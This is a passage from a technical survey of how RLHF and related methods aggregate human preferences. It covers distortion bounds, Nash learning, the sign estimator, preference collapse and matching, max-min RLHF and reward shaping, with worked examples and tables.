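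Paraphrases can cause the same problem, since adding near-copies of an answer increases its share of the sampled responses. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, but it requires choosing how to measure the distance between two responses.

### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far average utility can fall when one reward model serves many users. In their model, users have utilities between 0 and 1 and choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, all with the same sharpness κ (they call it β). A method's *distortion* is the largest possible ratio, over all populations of users, of the best average utility that any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility that the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users could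 get twice as much utility on average.

Even without a KL limit, when every policy is permitted, no method can guarantee a distortion of 1. Suppose κ = 4.6, and 19% of users value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 81% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority nearly always choose a, but the majority choose against it only 61% of the time because their preference is weak. As a result, a wins half its comparisons, and so does every other response. Anonymous comparisons, one per person, therefore can't distinguish a from the rest, even though its average utility is 0.19 and theirs is 0.08. If there are many responses, any method will almost certainly fail to pick out a.

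As the majority's stake shrinks and the number of responses grows, the ratio in this example approaches

D(κ) = (κ/2) · (1 + e^−κ) / (1 − e^−κ)

which is close to κ/2 once κ is more than about 4. So no method that sees a single comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below D(κ). With several comparisons per person, a clever method might notice that the same people keep choosing a. The bound still applies to RLHF, though, and to any other method that rarely picks a response that loses to all the others.

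RLHF does worse than this bound. With no KL limit, it puts all the probability on the response with the highest Borda score, and Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most D(κ)² and, for large κ, at least about κ. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, explained below, achieves D(κ) exactly. Their formulas give the following values:

| Sharpness κ | Chance of picking the worst response over the best | Nash learning | RLHF, at least | RLHF, at most |
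|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

Careful users make the problem harder because their choices reveal only how they rank the responses, not how strongly they prefer one to another. When users sometimes pick the response they like less, the frequency of these mistakes shows how strong the preference is. Gölz and colleagues suggest the middle row as a plausible case and regard 2.34 as quite a reasonable worst-case guarantee. RLHF's figures for the same users are worse but hardly catastrophic.

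### What a KL limit can do

If average utility falls catastrophically, the cause is the KL limit on drift from the reference model. Without that limit, RLHF only has to get the top response roughly right. The limit can make that response unreachable, and RLHF must then choose among lower-ranked responses, whose order may be much less reliable.

Gölz and colleagues build an example from three responses. The version below keeps their design and sets κ = 4.6:

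| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for the majority (96%) | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for the minority (4%) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Chance of beating c | 4.6% | 4.9% | |

In a direct comparison, a beats b about 70% of the time. But if c appears in the comparison data far more often than a or b (at these numbers, at least 115 times as often as either), the reward model learns about a and b almost entirely from their comparisons with c. The majority choose c over a 97% of the time and c over b 99% of the time, so their preference for a over b has little effect on the fitted reward. The minority choose b over c 99% of the time but are indifferent between a and c, so their preference for b over a has a much larger effect. The fitted reward therefore ranks c first, b second and a last.

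The base policy gives c a tiny probability ε and splits the rest evenly between a and b. The KL limit is log 2 (0.69 nats), just enough to move all the probability from an even split onto one of two responses, so the policy can choose almost freely between a and b. It can't raise the probability of c much, because raising it to t requires roughly t·log(1/ε) nats, and log(1/ε) is huge. RLHF therefore puts nearly all the probability on b and gets an average utility of 0.04. The best policy within the KL limit puts nearly all of it on a and gets 0.21, about five times as much.

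The gap widens quickly as κ grows, because the minority needed to push b above a shrinks in proportion to e^−κ, and the average utility of b shrinks with it. The majority's utility for a is set at 1/κ, which falls much more slowly. At κ = 10, the ratio can reach about 640. In this sense, RLHF's distortion under a KL limit is exponential in κ. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion has no upper limit at any value of κ if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently. They note that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the same Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

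A large ratio doesn't necessarily mean a large loss of utility. At κ = 10, the 640-fold loss is a fall from 0.1 to almost zero, or about a tenth of the utility scale. If the majority valued a at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the worst ratio would be only about 37, but users would lose nearly half the scale. The ratio also depends on which outcome counts as zero utility. That zero point can't be inferred from comparisons and doesn't affect any method's choices. The distortion results are therefore better evidence about which methods can go badly wrong, and why, than about how much real users lose.

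### Does the exponential loss matter in practice?

The example works only if c dominates the comparisons and is almost absent from the base policy. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that the example relies on this mismatch and leave open what happens without it.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, study that question for a version of RLHF that clips the fitted rewards. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between μ and the base policy. They prove that, in what they call a representative regime, the distortion is of order κB, up to logarithmic factors. When the two distributions are identical (B = 0), it is of order κ, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. They conclude that exponential loss results from the mismatch between the distributions and is not a basic property of RLHF.

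The two papers are consistent. In the full proof of the exponential bound, Gölz and colleagues choose an ε below exp(−2e^κ), which at κ = 4.6 is about 10⁻⁸⁶. B must then be at least about 2e^κ, so a loss of order κB is exponential in κ. Oko and colleagues add a reason to think that such cases are rare. Although any particular long response can easily have a probability of 10⁻⁸⁶ under a language model, c stands for every response that users would like about as much, including paraphrases, so the base model would have to be practically incapable of producing any of them.

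Developers also have some control over B. If they sample the responses for comparison from the model they are about to tune, the mismatch is close to zero. If they borrow a reward model trained on other models' responses, as the *Rufus-Air* recipe may well do with its public one, they have no such assurance. (A related mismatch between the base policy and the labelled data causes separate problems for DPO, which come up later with changed anchors.)

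Oko and colleagues make a good case that RLHF serves the average user tolerably when the data matches the model, but "within a constant factor" still allows a real difference. For RLHF without clipping, the lower bound of about κ holds even when the distributions match, which is twice what Nash learning guarantees at high κ.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning uses the table of win rates directly as the payoffs of a game. This avoids reducing the table to one score per response, which is where the problem starts.

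Two players each choose a policy within the KL limit. Each policy produces a response, a random user picks the one they prefer, and the winning player takes a point from the other. Both players have the same options and one's gain is the other's loss, so the game has an equilibrium in which neither expects to come out ahead. The method returns the equilibrium policy, ν, so no policy within the KL limit beats it more than half the time.

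This property is enough to guarantee a decent average utility. Let π be the permitted policy with the highest average utility. Since ν wins at least half its contests with π, the average of P(x beats y) − ½ is at least zero when x comes from ν and y from π. For utilities between 0 and 1, the shape of the logistic curve also gives

P(x beats y) − ½ ≤ κ[L·u(x) − ℓ·u(y)]

where u now stands for average utility across users, L = 1/4 is the slope of the curve at zero, and ℓ = (σ(κ) − ½)/κ is the slope of the straight line from its midpoint to its value at κ. Averaging over x and y gives 0 ≤ L·U(ν) − ℓ·U(π), so U(π)/U(ν) is at most L/ℓ, and this equals D(κ). The proof places no condition on μ or on the base policy. It requires only that the permitted policies form a closed convex set, so it would also work with a limit on the chi-squared divergence from the previous section. RLHF's guarantee is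 weaker because its proof has to use the inequality twice: the Borda score compares the winning response with a random draw from μ, and never directly with the best response.

In the three-response example, Nash learning gets the right answer. The policy can't reach c, and a is preferred to b in 70% of comparisons, so the equilibrium puts nearly all the probability on a.

Nash learning doesn't help with the summaries. A medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, and when one response beats every other, the equilibrium without a KL limit puts all the probability on it. Nash learning would give everyone the same medium summaries as RLHF, with three quarters of the best average utility, which is well above the minimum it guarantees. It protects users from an odd comparison distribution, but it has no more information than RLHF about how strongly people feel.

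The two methods also differ when majority preferences form a cycle. If most people prefer x to y, most prefer y to z, and most prefer z to x, no set of scores can match all three preferences. Nash learning instead spreads probability over the three responses. Adding exact copies of a response does not affect Nash learning, though Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-copies can.

In practice, developers replace the hard limit with a KL penalty on each player, and train the policy by having it compete against responses from its own earlier versions. Gölz and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds. The trained policy's average utility is at least 1/D(κ) of the best achievable by any policy with no more drift. They don't define distortion itself this way because a method that always returned the base model would have zero drift, so it would be compared only with itself and get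 a perfect score.

### The sign estimator

No method can recover average utility from anonymous comparisons in general, so doing better than D(κ) requires assumptions or more information about users.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows which users RLHF neglects. It assumes that each user's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted reward then points in the direction of a weighted average of the users' preferences, where each user's weight is the average variance of their choices. Users who are nearly indifferent therefore count heavily, while users who always know what they want hardly count because their choices have almost no variance.

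They then assume that tastes are symmetric, meaning that for every response, users' utilities are equally likely to be above or below the average by any given amount. Standard economic models with normally distributed tastes satisfy this. Under symmetry, one response has higher average utility than another exactly when it wins more than half of their comparisons. The size of the majority is still a misleading measure of the difference in average utility.

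So the method uses only the direction. It seeks the reward that matches as many individual choices as possible, rather than fitting win rates with the usual logarithmic loss. Counting matches gives a step function that gradient-based training can't optimize, so Aouad and colleagues replace the step with a smooth curve and gradually steepen it. Nothing else in the training pipeline has to change. For linear utilities, this recovers the direction of the average preference vector but not its length. The direction is enough to determine the family of tilted policies, and the reward strength can be chosen separately.

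They tested the method on 200 simulated people. Each was GPT-4o-mini prompted with a summary of a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions, and they judged 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average preferences fell from 63 degrees under the standard fit to 41 degrees. The share of pairs in the wrong order fell from about 13% to under 8%. Sorting users into two groups and fitting a reward to each also improved on the standard fit, but by less, and it required knowing who gave which answers. The simulated tastes were not symmetric, which is encouraging. But they were also fairly similar, with two people's choice probabilities typically differing by about 10 percentage points, and real users may disagree more. (When the team exaggerated the differences, the advantage of the sign estimator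 grew.)

Symmetry is least plausible where a few people care a great deal, and Aouad and colleagues' own criticism of RLHF contains such a case. Suppose that 70% of users prefer the first of two responses by one unit and the other 30% prefer the second by ten. The second is better by 2.3 units on average, but the first wins 51% of comparisons. RLHF, the sign estimator and Nash learning would all pick the first, because with only two responses there is a single win rate, and all three methods pick the response that wins more often.

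### Using annotator identity

Resolving a case like that requires some information about who made which judgment. Shirali and colleagues show that even knowing only that two judgments came from the same person helps.

A win rate near 50% could mean that everyone is unsure or that the population is split into two firm camps. If everyone is unsure, one answer from a person says little about their next answer. If there are camps, it says a lot. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict two judgments by the same person jointly, and use it to estimate V, the variance across users in the utility difference between two responses. They then correct DPO's predicted win rate from σ(Δ) to

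σ(Δ) + ½ · σ″(Δ) · V

where Δ is the average utility difference and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Standard DPO is the case V = 0. The correction is only approximate, and it can be poor when disagreement is very strong. In their small synthetic test, it moved the policy from the compromise responses that DPO preferred toward the ones with the highest average utility, and multiplying the correction by more than the theoretical amount worked better still.

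The correction can be exact with much richer data, in which one person of every type judges each pair. If Δᵢ is type i's utility difference between y and z, the judges all choose y with probability ∏σ(Δᵢ) and all choose z with probability ∏σ(−Δᵢ). Among unanimous judgments, the odds of y over z are therefore exp(ΣΔᵢ), where the sum is the average utility difference times the number of types. A developer can fit DPO to the unanimous cases, rescale, and recover the right policy.

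The drawback is that this throws away every case where people disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must ignore the disagreements. They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on conversations relabelled by three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for direct training. To get enough unanimous labels, they redrew the simulated judgments for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

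More practically, they suggest that developers who can identify types fit a reward model for each type, average the rewards, and use the average to relabel the data. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain structural assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of types. How long people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

### What an average says about one user

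One technical reason so much of this work aims at the average is that comparisons never reveal the zero point of anyone's utility. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of users' utilities rank responses in the same order wherever the zero points lie. A rule that protects the worst-off user, for example, needs information about the zero points that comparisons don't provide. But this limit on what the data can support doesn't make the average a good guide to how any one person fares.

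Even average utility depends on a convention. Gölz and colleagues give every user the same κ, which treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences. A user who feels strongly but chooses carelessly therefore counts for less in the average.

More importantly, average utility can be as high as possible while some users do badly. The two users from the first section have equal and opposite preferences between A and B, so whatever one gains the other loses, and every policy gives them the same average utility. A model that always answers A therefore has the best possible average, even though it never gives the user who prefers B what they want. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point with two responses, one worth 2 to everybody and the other worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Both have an average utility of 2, but half the users are better off with the second response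 and half are worse off.

Low distortion can leave a particular user worse off. In the three-response example, RLHF puts nearly all the probability on b, which is the response the 4% minority want. Nash learning moves that probability to a, which raises average utility from 0.04 to 0.21 but lowers the minority's utility from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

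## Minority preferences: preference matching and max-min objectives

A model can achieve high average utility while leaving a minority with almost none, so some researchers have tried other objectives. In preference matching, the model gives each answer as often as people prefer it. Max-min RLHF sorts people into groups and trains the model to do as well as possible for the worst-off group.

### Preference collapse

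Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, 40% prefer answer B, and the base policy gives A 90% of the time. With enough comparisons, the Bradley–Terry fit puts A's reward log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above B's, which predicts the 60/40 split exactly. The tilt multiplies A's odds of 9:1 by 1.5^(1/β). At β = 1 the tuned odds are 13.5:1, so A appears 93% of the time. At β = 0.1 they are about 519:1, so A appears 99.8% of the time.

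Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the near-disappearance of minority answers *preference collapse*. It can happen even with an accurate reward model, as it does here, where the reward correctly reflects the preferences of the 40% but the tuned policy almost never gives the answer they prefer. Their paper, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, also shows that replacing KL with another penalty from the same family does not remove the bias.

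The problem comes partly from the base policy's lean toward A, which the penalty preserves, and partly from the reward strength. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that, for two answers, the tilt raises the population shares to the power 1/β. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%, even if the base policy favours neither answer.

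A larger β reduces the sharpening but keeps more of the base policy's lean, so adjusting β can't fix both. In this example no value gives 60/40, since even an infinitely strong penalty leaves A at 90%. If the base policy instead gave A only 10% of the time, tuning at β = 1 would raise A to just 14%, and the majority would be underrepresented. So KL tuning doesn't always favour the majority. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cautions that whether the optimum is more concentrated than human preferences depends on the reward, the base policy and the human target.

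### The matching regulariser

Xiao and colleagues look for a replacement for the KL penalty that would make the optimal policy reproduce the reward model's shares:

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

For two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry choice probability. They add to the reward an unknown bonus b, which depends only on the policy's own probability for the response, so the policy maximises Σ π(y)[r(y) + b(π(y))]. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. The derivative with respect to π(y) must therefore be the same for every response:

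r(y) + b(π) + π·b′(π) = constant

If the optimum is the matching policy, r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this gives

b(π) + π·b′(π) = −log π + constant

The left-hand side is the derivative of π·b(π). Integrating and dividing by π gives

b(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The two constants add fixed amounts to the objective, so they don't affect which policy is best. That leaves −log π, whose average over the policy's responses is the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. Preference matching therefore maximises expected reward plus entropy. This is the usual objective with β = 1 and a base policy that gives every possible response the same probability.

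### Why matching fails on free text

If every possible response starts out equally likely, nonsense is far more likely than sensible text because there are vastly more nonsensical responses. OPT-1.3B, one of the two models that Xiao and colleagues trained, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. If one string in 10²⁰ made sense, sensible text would need about 46 more units of reward than nonsense to appear half the time, whereas the difference in reward between A and B is 0.41 units.

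When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, it produced unreadable text with a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step. The gap was much smaller for Llama-2-7B (7.15 compared with 5.48), presumably because training stopped well short of the optimum.

Their conditional variant uses the base policy to decide which responses are plausible. It sets a threshold τ (they call it α). Responses with a base probability of at least τ get the matching bonus, and the rest get the ordinary KL penalty at β = 1. The optimum is

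- π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)) if p(y) ≥ τ
- π(y) ∝ p(y)·exp(r(y)) otherwise

Any two responses above the threshold appear in the proportions the reward implies. This match fails when the majority's answer is above the threshold and the minority's is below it. In the 60/40 example, a threshold of 0.05 gives a perfect match. At 0.3, the factor of 0.9 drops out for A, but the factor of 0.1 remains for B. The odds of A over B become 15:1, so B appears 6.3% of the time, slightly less than the 6.9% it gets from ordinary KL tuning.

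### What the matching experiments found

Xiao and colleagues trained both models by reinforcement learning, using reward models fitted to the public HH-RLHF comparisons. They tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which presumably apply to single tokens, since whole responses almost never have probabilities that high.

To measure success, they generated two responses to each test prompt and calculated how the language model divided its probability between them. They took the KL divergence between this division and the reward model's predicted choice, where zero is a perfect match. The table gives the comparisons behind their headline improvements of 29% and 41%. In both methods, β divides the reward.

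| Model | Method | Matching divergence | Perplexity | Length (tokens) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | KL penalty | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Conditional, τ = 0.3 | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | KL penalty | 1.16 | 6.81 | 110 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Conditional, τ = 0.5 | 0.68 | 7.08 | 229 | 1.71 |

The improved scores are still far from a match. A model would score 1.57 if it always gave a response that, according to the reward model, people would choose only 21% of the time. Text quality fell slightly at these settings and sharply at the lowest threshold, where perplexity at β = 1 reached 10.7 for Llama and 20.8 for OPT.

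Responses more than doubled in length. Entropy fell, which is odd for a method built on an entropy bonus. The threshold probably lowered it by favouring outputs that were already likely under the base model. Drift also rose, with the reported KL for Llama going from 0.01 to 0.07. If those figures are per token, as their size suggests, the total per response rose from about 1 nat to about 18.

The measure is also questionable because it compares the probabilities of two particular strings. Xiao and colleagues found that the base model usually puts nearly all its relative probability on one string of a pair, and they suggest that differences in length may be the reason. A model could express two opinions equally often and still give one string a thousand times the probability of the other. None of their metrics measures whether people liked the responses, so we can't tell from the experiments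 whether matching raised anyone's utility.

### A partial version of matching

Slocum and colleagues take a less drastic approach. The KL penalty combines a bonus for entropy with a penalty for responses that the base policy considers unlikely. Ordinary tuning gives both the weight β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight, h (they call it α), so the optimum becomes

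π(y) ∝ p(y)^(β/h) · exp(r(y)/h)

This belongs to the same family as the temper-and-tilt formula. Setting h = β gives ordinary KL tuning, while setting h = 1 gives the population's shares, adjusted for what remains of the base policy's bias. With h = 1 and β = 0.1, A appears 65% of the time in the 60/40 example, close to its 60% share. But raising base probabilities to the power 0.1 also weakens their protection against nonsense. A string that was a trillion times less likely than another becomes only about 16 times less likely.

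They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct at β = 0.1 with h up to 11 times as large. More entropy made the responses more diverse and eventually lowered their quality, though the text never became mostly nonsense. The best results came from settings between ordinary tuning and full preference matching. On hard school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts allowed, a similarly trained model beat standard DPO by 10%, but standard DPO did best on easier problems.

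Slocum and colleagues suggest that full matching may do worse because much disagreement is noise. Annotators disagreed 37% of the time in the HH-RLHF data, and researchers attribute much of this to random error. Suppose a 60/40 split comes from people who all mildly prefer A but sometimes choose carelessly. Matching then gives everyone the worse answer 40% of the time, and favouring the majority corrects this.

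### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the loss of diversity to reward maximisation itself. In their analysis, the update to an outcome is its current probability times its advantage (its reward minus the policy's average reward). If two outcomes share the highest reward and worse ones still have some probability, the more probable of the two grows faster. Their claim that this makes collapse inevitable even when rewards are equal is too strong, because if all rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the exact update changes nothing.

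Their remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by its current probability. The score that determines outcome i's probability then changes at the rate

rᵢ − pᵢ · Σ rₖ

and settles where pᵢ = rᵢ / Σ rₖ. Each outcome's probability becomes proportional to its reward, whereas preference matching makes it proportional to the exponential of the reward. A KL penalty, if the developer adds one, pulls the result back toward the base policy.

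In practice, they sample a group of responses and divide each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome, with a floor to prevent extreme values. On HypoSpace, a benchmark that asks for as many valid hypotheses as possible, this raised the share of valid causal graphs found from 16% with ordinary GRPO to 44%, and on a 3D reconstruction task it raised the share from 32% to 90%. They also tested the method on drug discovery, but not on human preferences.

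Preferences would be harder to handle than these tasks because the method depends on the absolute values of the rewards, which comparisons don't determine. With a reward of 0.41 for A and 0 for the alternative, the model would always produce A. Adding 1 to both rewards would reduce A's share to 58%, and adding 10 would reduce it to 51%. A developer could instead use exp(r) as the reward to restore the 60/40 split.

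The method also needs a way to identify when two responses count as the same outcome. Free-text responses to a prompt are nearly all different, so each would have the same frequency in its group and the scaling would have no effect. But if a developer could label the opinion behind each response, scaling would have an advantage over matching. Suppose people could phrase opinion A in 35 ways and opinion B in 7, all with the same reward. Matching over strings would give A 83% of the time, while scaling by opinion would give each 50%. Sinha and colleagues tested an analogous case on a grid, with 35 paths to one goal and 7 to another. Ordinary GRPO almost always ended up at the first goal, while their method continued to reach both.

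### Max-min RLHF

Preference matching still uses one reward for everybody. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue that a single reward is the wrong starting point when the population contains distinct groups. If there are two groups and one makes up a share η of the annotators, the pooled choice probabilities differ from that group's by 1 − η times the difference between the two groups' probabilities. The single reward's fit is therefore worst for small groups with unusual tastes.

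Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into what they call an impossibility result. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, and write D for the maximum length of a feature vector and ε for how much a group's choices differ from everyone else's. The parameters of the pooled reward must then differ from the group's own by at least ε(1 − η)/4D. From this they derive a minimum *alignment gap*, the KL-penalised reward the group loses under the shared policy compared with a policy tuned for that group alone.

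The theorem gives a good reason to expect trouble for minorities, but it doesn't single out RLHF. When groups want different things, any policy they share leaves at least one of them with a gap. That includes the max-min policy, which maximises

minᵤ Rᵤ(π) − β · KL(π‖p)

where Rᵤ(π) is group u's expected reward.

The algorithm first sorts annotators into groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, and refits each model to its own annotators. It repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. During reinforcement learning, it computes each group's average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise the lowest one. *MPO* (2025) relates the method to tuning on a weighted average of the groups' rewards, with the weights chosen as unfavourably as possible. It also notes that competing objectives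 can make training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of computation.

In the 60/40 example, suppose everyone values their favourite answer at 1 and the other at 0. At β = 1, the minority is still the worst-off group even after the tilt toward B, so the max-min policy is that tilted policy, which gives answer B 23% of the time. When β is 0.45 or less, the max-min policy is 50/50. Group size doesn't affect this, so if only 1% of people preferred B, the other 99% would still get their favourite just half the time.

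The unknown zero points affect the result. If the minority's reward for both answers were one unit higher, the majority would always look worse off, and at β = 1 the policy would give A 96% of the time.

### What the max-min experiments found

The first experiment used GPT-2 and film reviews, with 80% of the simulated annotators preferring positive reviews and 20% preferring short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while training on the max-min objective produced reviews that were both positive and fairly short. This case is easy because a review can satisfy both groups at once.

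The second used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from three pairs of opposed groups. The clustering put every annotator in the right group after four rounds, though real people are unlikely to separate so cleanly. GPT-4 then compared the tuned models with the original on 50 prompts. The table gives win rates for the first and second group in each pair. In the skewed data, the second group is the minority.

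| Groups | Max-min | One reward, equal groups | One reward, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Pair 2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Pair 3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Chakraborty and colleagues report a 33% improvement for minorities, which is the relative increase from 45.1% to 60.0%. But the max-min models seem to have learned from groups of equal size, so the fairer comparison is the middle column, where the second group gains between 2 and 8 points. With 50 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 7 points, so gains of this size could be due to chance.

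The evidence that skewed data harms minorities is stronger. In all three pairs, the minority's win rate fell below 50%, meaning they liked the tuned model less than the original. In a separate test, the reward model's accuracy on one group's choices also fell, from 70% with equal groups to 42% when the other group was ten times as large, which is worse than guessing.

### What one person gets

The next table shows how often each person in the 60/40 example gets their favourite answer.

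| Policy | Person who likes A | Person who likes B | Average person | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 90% | 10% | 58% | 0 |
| KL tuning, β = 1 | 93% | 7% | 59% | 0.01 |
| KL tuning, β = 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 60% | 0.10 |
| Preference matching | 60% | 40% | 52% | 0.31 |
| Max-min, β ≤ 0.45 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.51 |

Matching greatly helps the person who likes B, but it drifts further from the base policy than KL tuning does and leaves the average person worse off than under the base policy. Under matching, the chance that someone gets their favourite answer equals the share of people who prefer it, so someone whose favourite only 1% of people share gets it 1% of the time. If the shares are s₁, s₂ and so on, the average person's chance is the sum of the squared shares. This can't exceed the largest share, so always giving the most popular answer does at least as well on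 average.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give another argument for proportionality in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. When opinion is almost evenly divided, a tiny shift can flip a majority-based policy from always choosing A to always choosing B, while a proportional policy barely changes. Proportionality also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. These are good reasons for a public system to prefer proportionality, but they concern fairness and stability more than how useful any one response is.

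Even proportionality is hard to achieve because, as Kim and colleagues show, pairwise comparisons don't reveal how many people rank each response first. Suppose half the population ranks three responses x, y, z and the other half ranks them z, y, x. Comparisons between any two responses then split 50/50. The same happens if half ranks them y, x, z and the other half z, x, y. Preference matching therefore gives each response a third of the time in both populations, even though y is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of half the people in the second.

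Xiao and colleagues motivate preference matching with the example of a restaurant chain that wants to know whether its customers prefer a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish, and by how much. A response that states the split would serve the chain much better than a single answer sampled with probabilities that match the split.

Max-min has a different weakness, which is that its guarantee covers groups rather than individuals. Each group's reward model pools its members' preferences, so a person who disagrees with the rest of their group can lose out. Making every person a separate group doesn't help much if they all share one policy. If a hundred people each want a different answer, the best max-min policy gives each of them their favourite 1% of the time.

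A model that knew who was asking could always give A to users who prefer A and B to users who prefer B. Its answers would still divide 60/40 overall, as matching requires. The drift would be 0.11 nats for each user who prefers A and 2.30 for each user who prefers B, or 0.98 on average. This approach would also require a separate reward for each user.

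## Shaping the reward to counter the base model's bias: the theory

Giving each user a personal reward model stops other people's tastes from affecting the reward, but it doesn't remove the base model's bias. In the first example, the user who likes B had a perfect personal reward and still got the neutral answer only 23% of the time at β = 1. One proposed remedy is reward shaping, in which developers transform the scores before fitting the policy to them. Any increasing transformation keeps the ranking of responses, but two rewards with the same ranking can produce very different policies because the tilt depends on differences in reward.

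### Log-sigmoid and sigmoid rewards

Earlier shaping methods dealt with nearly the opposite problem, a reward that tilts the model too strongly. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) consider two responses that would beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. A person would hardly notice the difference, but under the Bradley–Terry model the second response's reward is 2.3 higher, so at β = 1 the tilt multiplies its odds relative to the first by 10.

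They call a response good if it would beat a chosen reference response to the same prompt, and they want the tuned model to sample from the base policy's good responses. By Bayes' rule, that target is proportional to p(y) · P(good | y), and the Bradley–Terry model gives P(good | y) = σ(r(y) − r_ref). A tilt at β = 1 reaches the target if the shaped reward is

log σ(r(y) − r_ref)

In the example, the factor of 10 falls to 1.01 (99.9% divided by 99%). The shaped reward rises one for one with the original reward when the original is well below the reference, and levels off when it is well above.

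Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. That constant doesn't affect an ordinary tilt, but it changes where a curve flattens, so a reference reward has to be subtracted before the log-sigmoid is applied. For helpfulness, the team sampled 64 responses per prompt from the base model and set the reference at the estimated 85th percentile of their rewards. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than using the unchanged reward. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory predicts.

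The sum of log-sigmoid rewards also has a clear meaning. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent, it is the log probability that a response is good in both respects. A response with a 90% chance of being good in each respect has the same total original reward as one with a 45% chance in one respect and 99% in the other. The shaped rewards favour the first, which is 1.8 times as likely to be good in both.

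Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm and use σ(r(y) − r_ref), averaged over one or more reference responses. This reward lies between 0 and 1 and is steepest where a response is about as good as the reference, which is where training starts. Much of their argument concerns PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward the policy will earn. Very large rewards are hard to predict, and a poor critic leads to erratic updates. They prove that the variance of the returns is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is a discount factor, but at their setting of γ = 0.999 this limit is a million. A simpler argument gives a much tighter limit of 1/4, because the return, leaving out the KL terms, lies between 0 and 1.

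Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with the sigmoid reward for one pass through the data, and it won 71% of length-adjusted comparisons with the untuned model. With the raw reward, it lost almost all of them. Dividing the raw rewards by their observed range gave a 67% win rate, even though this is a linear change that works much like a larger β. Dividing by the standard deviation, which shrinks the rewards less, failed as badly as the raw reward. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from weaker optimization pressure, with the sigmoid's shape adding a little. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method hardly improves the best checkpoint of a training run. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer. They also found a smaller effect with GRPO, which has no critic.

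Wang, Nagpal and colleagues report higher win rates with their transformed reward than with the raw reward at every level of KL. This can be consistent with the result that no reward beats the true utility at equal KL. One explanation is that learned rewards are least reliable at high values, so flattening them there removes some of their errors. Another is that win rate also flattens out as answers improve. If a user cares only about the chance of beating the reference response, that chance is the utility, and tilting by the plain sigmoid reward gives the best policy at its level of KL. The same reward would serve a user badly if they gain much more from an excellent answer than from a good one.

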